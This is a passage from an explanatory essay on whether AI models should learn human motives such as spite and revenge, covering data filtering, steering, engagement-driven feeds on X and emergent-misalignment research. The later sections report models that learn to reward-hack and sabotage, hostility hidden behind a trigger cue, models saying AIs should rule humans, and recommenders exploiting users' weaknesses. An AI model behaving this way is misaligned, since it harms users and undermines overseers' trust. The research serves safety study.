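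All four models are old, and the two trained to reason at length were already more sensitive to cost than the other two. But the kind of punishment matters more here than the exact rates. The observer has suffered no injury, so the punishment is public-spirited rather than revenge, by the definition used earlier. People admire this kind of punishment, but most declined to carry it out in the Norwegian experiment and the one with witnesses. The models in *Outraged AI* behave like people who live up to their principles about fairness whatever it costs them, which fits an idealized, though harsh, picture of people quite well.

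### Missing motives and distorted ones

A system omits a motive if it never expects it, whatever happens. It distorts a motive if it expects it too often, too rarely, or in response to the wrong things. The two models that never punished in Bin Tareaf's experiment look like cases of omission, at least in that game. Most of the other evidence points to distortion. The models have a concept of retaliation, but they apply it at a two-point difference and give too little weight to what the punisher gives up. They also have a concept of villainy, but they make it more overt than it usually is.

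This is less of a problem for curation than blindness would be, because a system that still has the concept can perhaps be corrected. But distortion can be harder to notice. If an assistant never mentions retaliation, its user will eventually notice the omission and can stop relying on it, whereas an assistant that expects retaliation after every small unfairness sounds worldly. It might tell the caterer that her partner will retaliate if she politely reminds him about the debt, and persuade her to write off money he would have paid.

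### Putting the motives back

Telling a model to be selfish didn't close the gap between base and aligned models, but more specific information can help. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with records of people's behaviour in earlier experiments. A language model rated each person from 0 to 10 on features of that behaviour (30 features for public-goods games). A second model then simulated players under new rules, with one or more of these ratings in its prompt. They scored the simulations on a scale where 0 means no closer to the human results than an uninformed guess, and 100 means as close as another sample of people would be.

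| What the simulating model knew about each player | Score in public-goods games |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0 |
| A general persona (three different libraries) | −8.7, −1.5 and 18.6 |
| One feature: how sharply the player withdraws after others behave badly | 65.5 |
| Every feature that the records supported | 62.5 |

The most useful thing to add was how people respond to being treated badly. Many people start out generous and stop when others take advantage of them. The instruction to be selfish instead describes someone who is selfish from the start, which may be part of why it did so little in the repeated games.

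A player who stops contributing may only be protecting himself, though, rather than taking revenge. The score of 65.5 is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 38 to 68. And the remedy doesn't always carry over from one setting to another. In a trading game, the most useful feature was the size of the bundle of goods someone tends to propose, and profiles from one kind of game sometimes made predictions about another kind worse than no profile at all. If the caterer tells her assistant that her partner stopped speaking to his brother over a loan, that will probably help it more than a description of his age and politics, but a record of how he haggles with suppliers may not help it at all.

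Instead of profiles, Cheng and colleagues put equations from cognitive science into the prompt, such as one that makes a juror give too little weight to new evidence. Large models could follow these rules from the prompt alone. Small models couldn't, but reinforcement learning cut their error by 26.5 per cent on versions of the rules that weren't in their training. This error was measured against the equations, not against what real jurors believed, so a model can follow a rule perfectly and still mispredict people if the rule is wrong.

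Their equations all concern how people change their beliefs. A developer could try the same method with *x* + *wy*, the formula for spite, and vary *w* from person to person. It is unclear whether a language model would apply the formula consistently over a long quarrel. Simple equations can reproduce human behavior well without a language model. Bin Tareaf also used them to simulate people who contribute as long as others do. The simulated contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent of the endowment over ten rounds, much as people's do, while ten of the eleven language models showed no decline.

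A more direct remedy is to keep the base model for predictions. Shapira and colleagues recommend base models for simulating repeated interactions. An assistant could ask a base model how the partner will react and leave the advice to an aligned one. This is close to what the third camp wants, because the motives would stay in the model of people without entering the objective. But companies often don't release the base versions of their best models, and base models give usable answers only in certain formats. When Shapira and colleagues replaced a rigid answer format with ordinary language, the base models mostly stopped producing valid answers.

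### Removing the text instead

No mainstream filter specifically targets revenge or spite. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes most filtering as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages with explicit profanity or from particular sites. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, says that Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal data from the training text and plan to add detection for individual harms later. Research on the downsides of filtering mostly concerns toxicity, meaning rude, insulting or threatening language. Toxicity is an imperfect substitute for spite, because people can be spiteful politely and can swear without meaning harm.

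Early evidence that filtering has a downside came from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (tiny by current standards), on differently filtered text. They used a classifier to score each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 and removed everything above a chosen threshold. The more they removed, the less toxic text the models wrote, but the worse the models became at recognising toxic text. This happened even though the researchers had further trained every model on labelled examples of the recognition task.

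The strictest filter removed 39 per cent of the text and lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tasks by 2.7 per cent on average. Having less training text may explain some of that loss, but the kind of text also mattered. Removing the 8 per cent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores instead improved question answering by 1.7 per cent and gave the best recognition of toxic text.

In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time. Books contained much more profanity than the collection as a whole, but a classifier also rated their quality as above average. Without books, the model produced less toxic text but was slightly worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering out novels for their profanity also removes long accounts of things like envy between sisters or a thirty-year grudge, which usually describe what the characters were thinking.

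### Why bad text can make a model easier to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give a reason to doubt that filtered models behave better once developers have finished with them. Advocates of curation might otherwise accept that such models recognise less for the sake of better behaviour. The researchers trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, varying their share of the total from 0 to 25 per cent. As the share rose, the models steadily got better at detecting toxicity.

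Li and colleagues explain this geometrically. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. They measure how entangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other concept, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. If the direction for malice has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for complaining, pushing the model 10 units away from malice also pushes it 8 units away from complaining. The model might then struggle to help a user write a justified complaint.

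In a toy network, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as the researchers added examples of it. They didn't measure entanglement directly in the larger models. Instead, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, which identified toxic text more accurately in the model trained on 4chan data, as one would expect if its representation of toxicity were less entangled.

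They then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which pushes a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fair comparison is between models with about the same prediction error. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
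|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on clean data. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both tests. In the last two rows, it was much less toxic on one test and slightly more toxic on the other. Steered toxicity started to rise again when 4chan text made up more than about 10 per cent of the training data.

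The benefit also appeared with ordinary approval training, but its size depended on the method. Adding the 4chan text lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 38.9 to 27.5 when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but only from 39.3 to 37.6 when it was trained on examples of good answers alone.

This is encouraging for the third camp, because a system that represents malice clearly may be easier to keep from acting on it than one that represents it vaguely. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and 4chan posts teach a model more about abuse than about patient envy. Li and colleagues leave open whether the result extends beyond toxicity. The table also doesn't show that filtering is safer if someone removes the steering from a model with open weights, since the model trained on 4chan is then the more harmful one.

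### What a filter for spite would have to find

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that filtering training data limits harmful capabilities more effectively when it targets a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour, and that it can make open models harder to tamper with. This helps explain why developers might filter some things and not others. A developer can find most papers on virology and leave them out, but spite is scattered across divorce records, school memoirs, Shakespeare and restaurant reviews. A filter strict enough to catch most of it would remove much of what people have written about each other, and a lenient one would leave plenty of spite for the model to learn from.

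Whether a passage is harmful also depends on who uses it and for what purpose. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters and guardrails, annotators described the harm they saw in keeping or removing particular sentences. All four filters kept a sentence that one annotator said promoted prostitution and sexualised people by race. Another annotator objected to losing a practical description of how doctors examine warts, because people with warts might need it. Similarly, a passage on how to isolate a colleague would help a bully, but it would also help the person he is isolating understand what is happening.

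Filters may be especially likely to remove accounts by people who have been targets of abuse. Someone reporting abuse often has to quote it, and a classifier that looks for abusive words may not distinguish the report from the abuse itself. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites two earlier studies in which removing toxic text also removed text in minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. A model trained on the remaining text would learn from less writing by people who have been attacked for who they are.

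### A colleague whose slides keep disappearing

Suppose the woman whose colleague deleted her slides doesn't know he did it. Over two months, her slides vanish twice, a meeting invitation never reaches her, and a client hears that she is ill when she isn't. She asks an assistant what might be going wrong. Each incident could have an innocent explanation, so the assistant has to consider them together.

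Suppose, using invented figures, that each incident is three times as likely if the colleague means her harm as if he doesn't, and that the incidents are otherwise independent. Four of them multiply the odds of malice by 3⁴, or 81. The assistant's conclusion should then depend on how likely it thought malice was to begin with.

| Chance of malice the assistant starts with | Chance after four incidents |
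|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 7.5% |
| 2% | 62% |
| 20% | 95% |

An assistant with no concept of spite is in the top row, and it will keep recommending better file names no matter how many more incidents occur. Approval training is more likely to put an assistant in the second row, where it can still reach the right answer but needs much more evidence than she has. An assistant in the bottom row has the opposite problem, because it would be nearly certain of malice in any office with a bad filing system and might lead her to accuse an innocent man.

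An assistant can also start with a reasonable estimate but misread the evidence. If it expects malice to look like open aggression, as the models in the role-playing test often did, it will take the colleague's good manners as a sign that he is harmless. Suppose each incident therefore multiplies its odds of malice by 1.5 instead of 3. Its estimate then rises from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent instead of 62.

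Some advice is good whether her colleague is malicious or the software is faulty, such as keeping copies of her slides and confirming meetings herself. But she may also ask whether to give him her password while she is on holiday, or let him speak to the client in her place. An assistant that can't treat spite as a real possibility will probably tell her that sharing the work is a good way to rebuild trust.

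## Whether a system that knows these motives will exploit or adopt them

An assistant that understood spite well enough to warn the woman about her colleague could also exploit her, using her motives to get something out of her. If its maker earned money from every conversation, for example, the assistant could feed her suspicions of the colleague so that she came back each morning. Adoption is a separate danger, in which a system that has learned about spite comes to want people to suffer. A system can exploit people's grudges without having any of its own, and a spiteful system may know very little about people.

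### A recommender that learns your weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI that knows how people go wrong is more dangerous than one that knows what they value. They support this with a simulated system that recommends one of 1,000 videos to the same user each day and scores a point if he watches it to the end.

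Each video has five features that bear on what the user enjoys, such as its genre, and five that act as tricks, such as cliffhangers. The user has five tastes and five weaknesses to match, and all of these are numbers between 0 and 1. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video and his tastes, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and his weaknesses. The chance that he watches to the end is:

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

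A video benefits him only by matching his tastes. Watching it is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to him, and any other use of his time counts as 0, so a video is worth watching only if Δ_R² is below 0.1.

A system that knew all ten numbers about the user got its videos watched about 77 per cent of the time and left users at about −2.4. An aligned system, which always picked the video closest to the user's tastes, got its videos watched about 46 per cent of the time but left users at about +3.

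The −2.4 follows roughly from the 77 per cent. For the user to finish that many videos, the two squared distances have to add up to about 0.26. The two count equally in the formula, so a system that maximises views will tend to divide the mismatch evenly, at 0.13 each. A video with a Δ_R² of 0.13 is worth −3 to someone who watches it, and 77 per cent of −3 is −2.3. The user loses out because the system picks a mediocre video that is hard to turn off over a good one he might skip.

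### How much of the harm comes from knowledge

Gorman and Armstrong also tested systems that began with less information. One was given only the user's tastes, another only his weaknesses, and a third nothing about him. At first, the system given his weaknesses did him the most harm and the one given his tastes did the least. But all three kept learning from what he watched and moved towards −2.4. In another version, the system learned one of the user's ten numbers each time he rejected a video, and it soon performed about as well as the system that had full information from the start.

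Withholding information therefore protected users only for a while, but changing the objective made a lasting difference. When Gorman and Armstrong gave the aligned system full knowledge too, it left users 5.4 units better off than the fully informed system that maximised views.

Still, the system with the wrong objective used its knowledge to do the damage. If a system that maximised views could never detect a video's tricks, it could get more views only by matching the user's tastes. It would then pick the same videos as the aligned system and leave him at +3. Gorman and Armstrong are right that such ignorance would protect people, but it is hard to keep a system ignorant when it gets daily feedback on what people watch.

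Knowing someone's weaknesses can also help a system that is trying to benefit him. Here are three invented videos, scored with the same formulas:

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance he finishes it | Worth to him if he does | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.035 | 0.80 | 43% | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 70% | 5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.13 | 77% | −3 | −2.3 |

A system that maximises views picks C. The aligned system in the simulation picks A, because it accounts only for his tastes. But B does him the most good on average, and a system can find it only by accounting for his weaknesses too. Some people would call using them this way manipulation, even though he gains from it. An assistant would do something similar if it persuaded the caterer to wait until morning by telling her how dignified she would look.

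### Is a disowned motive an irrationality?

Gorman and Armstrong define irrationality as any way in which a person's planner, the part that turns wants into actions, differs from a perfectly rational one. Revenge doesn't fit that definition, because the caterer wants to humiliate her partner and could pursue that goal rationally. Their warning about irrationalities therefore gives no reason to keep revenge out of a human model. Their advice to have AI systems learn people's values directly could even lead a system to learn her wish for revenge as one of her values and then serve it.

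They do, however, allow the assumptions that a system needs to infer values from behaviour to include rules for idealising those values, such as a rule that removes a person's unconscious prejudices and fears. A similar rule could treat revenge as irrational whenever the person disowns it, which amounts to the endorsement rule.

Reclassifying a motive in this way would not change what the simulated user watches, because tastes and weaknesses enter the viewing formula in the same way. Suppose one of his ten numbers measures how much he likes to see rivals humiliated. A system that finds him a humiliation video serves him if that number measures a taste and exploits him if it measures a weakness. His viewing record can't show which it is, so someone has to ask him or decide on his behalf.

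### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter, now X, and surveyed its users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted user behavior such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. An algorithm of this kind can use a motive without representing it as one, since it only has to predict that people will respond.

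The audit covered 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. At the same time, the researchers queried Twitter's data service for the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets of ratings separates the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow.

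| What users reported | Algorithm compared with most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| The reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| The reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, political tweets only | −0.18 |

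If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than a recent one about 63 per cent of the time. The last two rows matter more for exploitation. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so its choices didn't simply go against what they wanted. But they wanted its political tweets less than the ones it had passed over, and it amplified anger most in political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm.

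Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. They kept the ten tweets that each user had rated most favourably out of roughly twenty. This selection was less angry and less hostile than the algorithm's, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection.

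So when people could say what they wanted, they rejected some of the anger but kept the hostility toward their opponents. This fits the earlier evidence that people often approve of favouring their own side in politics. It also limits the endorsement rule, because a system that follows stated preferences will still serve the motives people are willing to state.

Political groups may be a special case. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues that defined groups by race or religion. It found that ranking by engagement showed people more from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may reject a bias towards their own race but endorse one towards their own party.

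Many tweets tied under this rule, because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility to the out-group fell sharply, and users did not see more from their own side. This tie-break counts hostility slightly against a tweet instead of ignoring it, but it does not override anything the user asked for.

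These results come from a single point in time and about twenty tweets per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more to choose from. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Later audits of X

Later work is consistent with these findings and suggests a mechanism. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 715 Americans who use X filled in a survey of Schwartz's values and shared their feeds in autumn 2024. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from the accounts they followed reflected their values, but posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with those values.

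The mismatch seems to come from replies. People tend to like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to what annoys them. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but the algorithm appears to have learned more from them than from more common kinds. A user who argues with a post she hates is therefore likely to see more posts like it. The study is observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. Epstein says he doesn't know why the mismatch was larger for Democrats.

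Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, offered some support for this explanation after the study came out. He said that the algorithm's reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude after X multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that figure. If it is right, X reduced the exploitation by changing how much different replies counted, without making the algorithm worse at predicting who would reply, as we would expect if most of the harm came from the objective.

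Replies may not be the full explanation, though. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X after the November 2024 American election, with a language model playing each user. The accounts could like posts, follow their authors, read the replies or move on, but they never posted anything. X still showed them more toxic and polarising material than a chronological feed would have. The algorithm may have inferred from other people's replies that such posts hold attention.

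Feeds ranked by what people value look very different from their original feeds. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users of X choose which of Schwartz's values to amplify or reduce, then re-ranked their feeds to match. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the new rankings scored an average of 0.06 when compared with the old ones, so they put about 53 per cent of pairs of posts in the same order, barely more than chance. Users could usually recognise the feed built on their values, although this became harder when they adjusted several values at once.

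*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found an even larger gap. Feeds that the participants arranged themselves had less in common with the engagement ranking than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds contained about as much material from the other political side as the engagement feed did, so they did not become echo chambers. That is more encouraging than the Twitter result, but people may be more even-handed in choosing news than in choosing company.

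### Whether exploiting a motive strengthens it

A feed that profits from hostility might also make people more hostile. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this over ten days by moving hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X. According to Northeastern University, people who saw less hostility became about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more became about 2 points cooler.

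Two points is a small change, but it happened in only ten days. The Decoder also reports that people with the less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on the site and gave fewer likes, so a company that makes money from users' attention has a reason not to offer such feeds.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, which randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement and made users' opinions more conservative, but had no significant effect on polarisation. This is compatible with the result from Piccardi and colleagues, who moved only the hostile posts, while Gauthier and colleagues changed the whole feed. Together, the two results suggest that a feed can gain engagement from hostility for weeks without making people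 measurably more hostile, at least when the hostility is mixed in with other content.

### How a system could become spiteful

None of these ranking algorithms needed ill will towards its users. The Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned with systems that do have it. Its theoretical 2023 report on spiteful AIs, which counts revenge as a form of spite, describes four ways such a motive could arise in training.

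The first is that spite can be useful as a threat. In the earlier bargaining game, a stranger known to be spiteful got an offer of 4 instead of 1. If developers train agents by having them bargain with each other, and the agents can learn which opponents are spiteful, training may reward spite.

Spite can also benefit an agent directly when developers select agents by rank. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can give up a point to destroy three of the other's. An agent trained to get as many points as possible will decline, because it would end up with 9 instead of 10. But if developers keep whichever agent finishes ahead, giving up the point turns a tie into a 9 to 7 win. An agent that simply likes to see others lose will do well under this kind of selection.

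A system may also pick up spite from people. If it learns by imitating someone who retaliates even when he gains nothing, it may come to want to retaliate, because that is a simple way to match what he does. The same can happen when a system infers its goals from human preferences.

Finally, a system may learn a behavior that is harmless in training but goes wrong in new situations. For example, two agents might cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. As long as neither betrays the other, they never carry out the threat, so its harshness doesn't hurt their performance and nothing in training would soften it. After release, one agent might mistake a technical fault for a betrayal and start punishing the other forever.

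Only imitation requires the system to learn about human spite. The other three could make a system spiteful even if it had never read about revenge and its list of values contained only good ones. Curation would therefore leave much of this danger in place. Most of the Center's proposed remedies concern how developers train agents, such as scoring them on their own results instead of their rank, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and rewarding agents for helping each other. The Center also suggests telling human demonstrators which behaviour to avoid.

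The Center thinks this would be worth doing even if an AI's other goals turned out badly. Suppose each side would lose 4 units in a conflict. An agent indifferent to the other side's welfare counts a loss of 4, but an agent that gives the other side's welfare a weight of −0.5 counts a net loss of only 2, so it has less reason to settle.

Removing spite also has risks. People will sometimes want an AI to punish another AI that cheats, and developers don't yet have a good test for telling useful punishment from spite. An AI known to lack spite might also get worse offers, because others would expect it to accept them. The Center expects this second effect to be small, because other agents often won't know how spiteful an AI is or will have already settled on their strategy.

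### Narrow training and broad hostility

Experiments have since shown that training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can lead to others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws it did not mention. The examples contained no hostile remarks, but when asked about unrelated subjects, the resulting model sometimes said that AIs should rule over humans or gave dangerous advice.

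The altered model gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time to eight questions that the researchers had selected, and about 6 per cent of the time to a wider set. The original model almost never did. The effect is real but inconsistent, since the altered model answered most questions normally.

They also trained another copy on the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code to teach a class about security. That copy showed almost no hostility, so the code alone can't have caused the hostility in the first copy. The first copy seems to have learned what sort of assistant would give people flawed code without telling them, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

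The hostile answers don't quite meet the definition of spite. The model gives up nothing by answering, so we can't tell whether it would sacrifice anything to make someone worse off. It may only have been playing a villain, but the dangerous advice would be about as harmful to a person who followed it.

These examples also trained the model to do harm in its own role as an assistant. Learning to predict that an angry man will delete his colleague's slides is different, because the model is predicting someone else's behavior. The experiment therefore shows that models can adopt a motive from being trained to behave badly themselves, but it doesn't show that they adopt motives from learning about other people's.

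### Knowing a villain without being one

The hostile character seems to come from what models learn about people. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers examined the internal activity of models that had changed in this way and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary training text, this pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made a normal model behave badly, and reducing it made a corrupted one behave better. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to repair a corrupted model.

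A model can represent a malicious character without behaving like one. The ordinary model already contained the villain pattern, yet it answered questions politely. Advocates of curation can fairly point out that a small change was enough to bring the pattern out, and that a model trained on less text about villains might not have had it. But because the researchers knew where to find the pattern, they could also use it to detect the change. Similarly, the models trained on abusive forum posts turned out to be easier to steer away from abuse.

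In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used a similar pattern for prevention. They increased a model's "evil" activity while training it on data that would otherwise have made it more malicious, then removed the increase afterwards. The model ended up less malicious than it would have been without this step. Their explanation is that the added activity already moved the model toward the responses in the data, so training changed the model itself less.

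The apparent motive also matters in more realistic training. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. When researchers told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. As with the security class, the effect of the same conduct on the model's later behaviour depended on what that conduct implied about its character.

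These results favor the third camp over the other two, but the arrangement it relies on is fragile. A language model uses much the same machinery to predict an avenger's next words as to write its own. Training keeps it from writing like him by fixing which character it speaks as, and a fairly small amount of further training can change that. Betley and colleagues also made a version that was hostile only when a particular cue appeared in the request and seemed harmless otherwise. A model that passes every test may therefore still have a motive that the tests didn't bring out.

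### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether a model's ability to predict vengeful people is separate from its own conduct by using two copies of the same model and changing one of these in each. They would train the first copy to predict vengeful people more accurately, using records of what such people did, and then check whether it had become more willing to take or recommend revenge. They would train the second to avoid vengeful conduct and then check whether it had become worse at predicting such conduct in other people.

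| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The first copy predicts better and acts as before, and the second acts better and predicts as before | Prediction and choice can be kept apart |
| The first copy becomes more vengeful | Learning about the motive leads to adopting it |
| The second copy predicts worse | Removing the motive from conduct also removes it from the human model |

The games in the previous section suggest that ordinary approval training produces something like the last row, but that training also rewarded pleasant forecasts. A fairer test would reward the second copy for accuracy when it forecasts and for good conduct when it acts. If its forecasts still got worse, the cause would be something more basic than the choice of reward.

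To provide evidence of spite, behavioral tests would have to let the model harm someone in a way that also sets back its own goal, as money-burning games do with people. They would also have to include situations unlike those in training, and some in which the model had no sign that anyone was testing it.

Exploitation needs a separate test, because a model could pass all of these and still use a person's grudges to keep her talking. Researchers could give two assistants the same human model, reward one for the length of its conversations and the other for what users say about them a month later, and count how often each brings up an old grievance. X could run a similar comparison with its own data if it changed the weight on replies, kept the predictor the same, and let outsiders measure the result.

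In a more direct experiment, researchers could suppress the "toxic persona" pattern and then ask the model how the caterer's partner will respond to the harsh letter. If the model still predicted that he would retaliate, designers could suppress the malice without losing the prediction. If it no longer did, they would have to get the prediction from a second model that had no part in choosing what to do.
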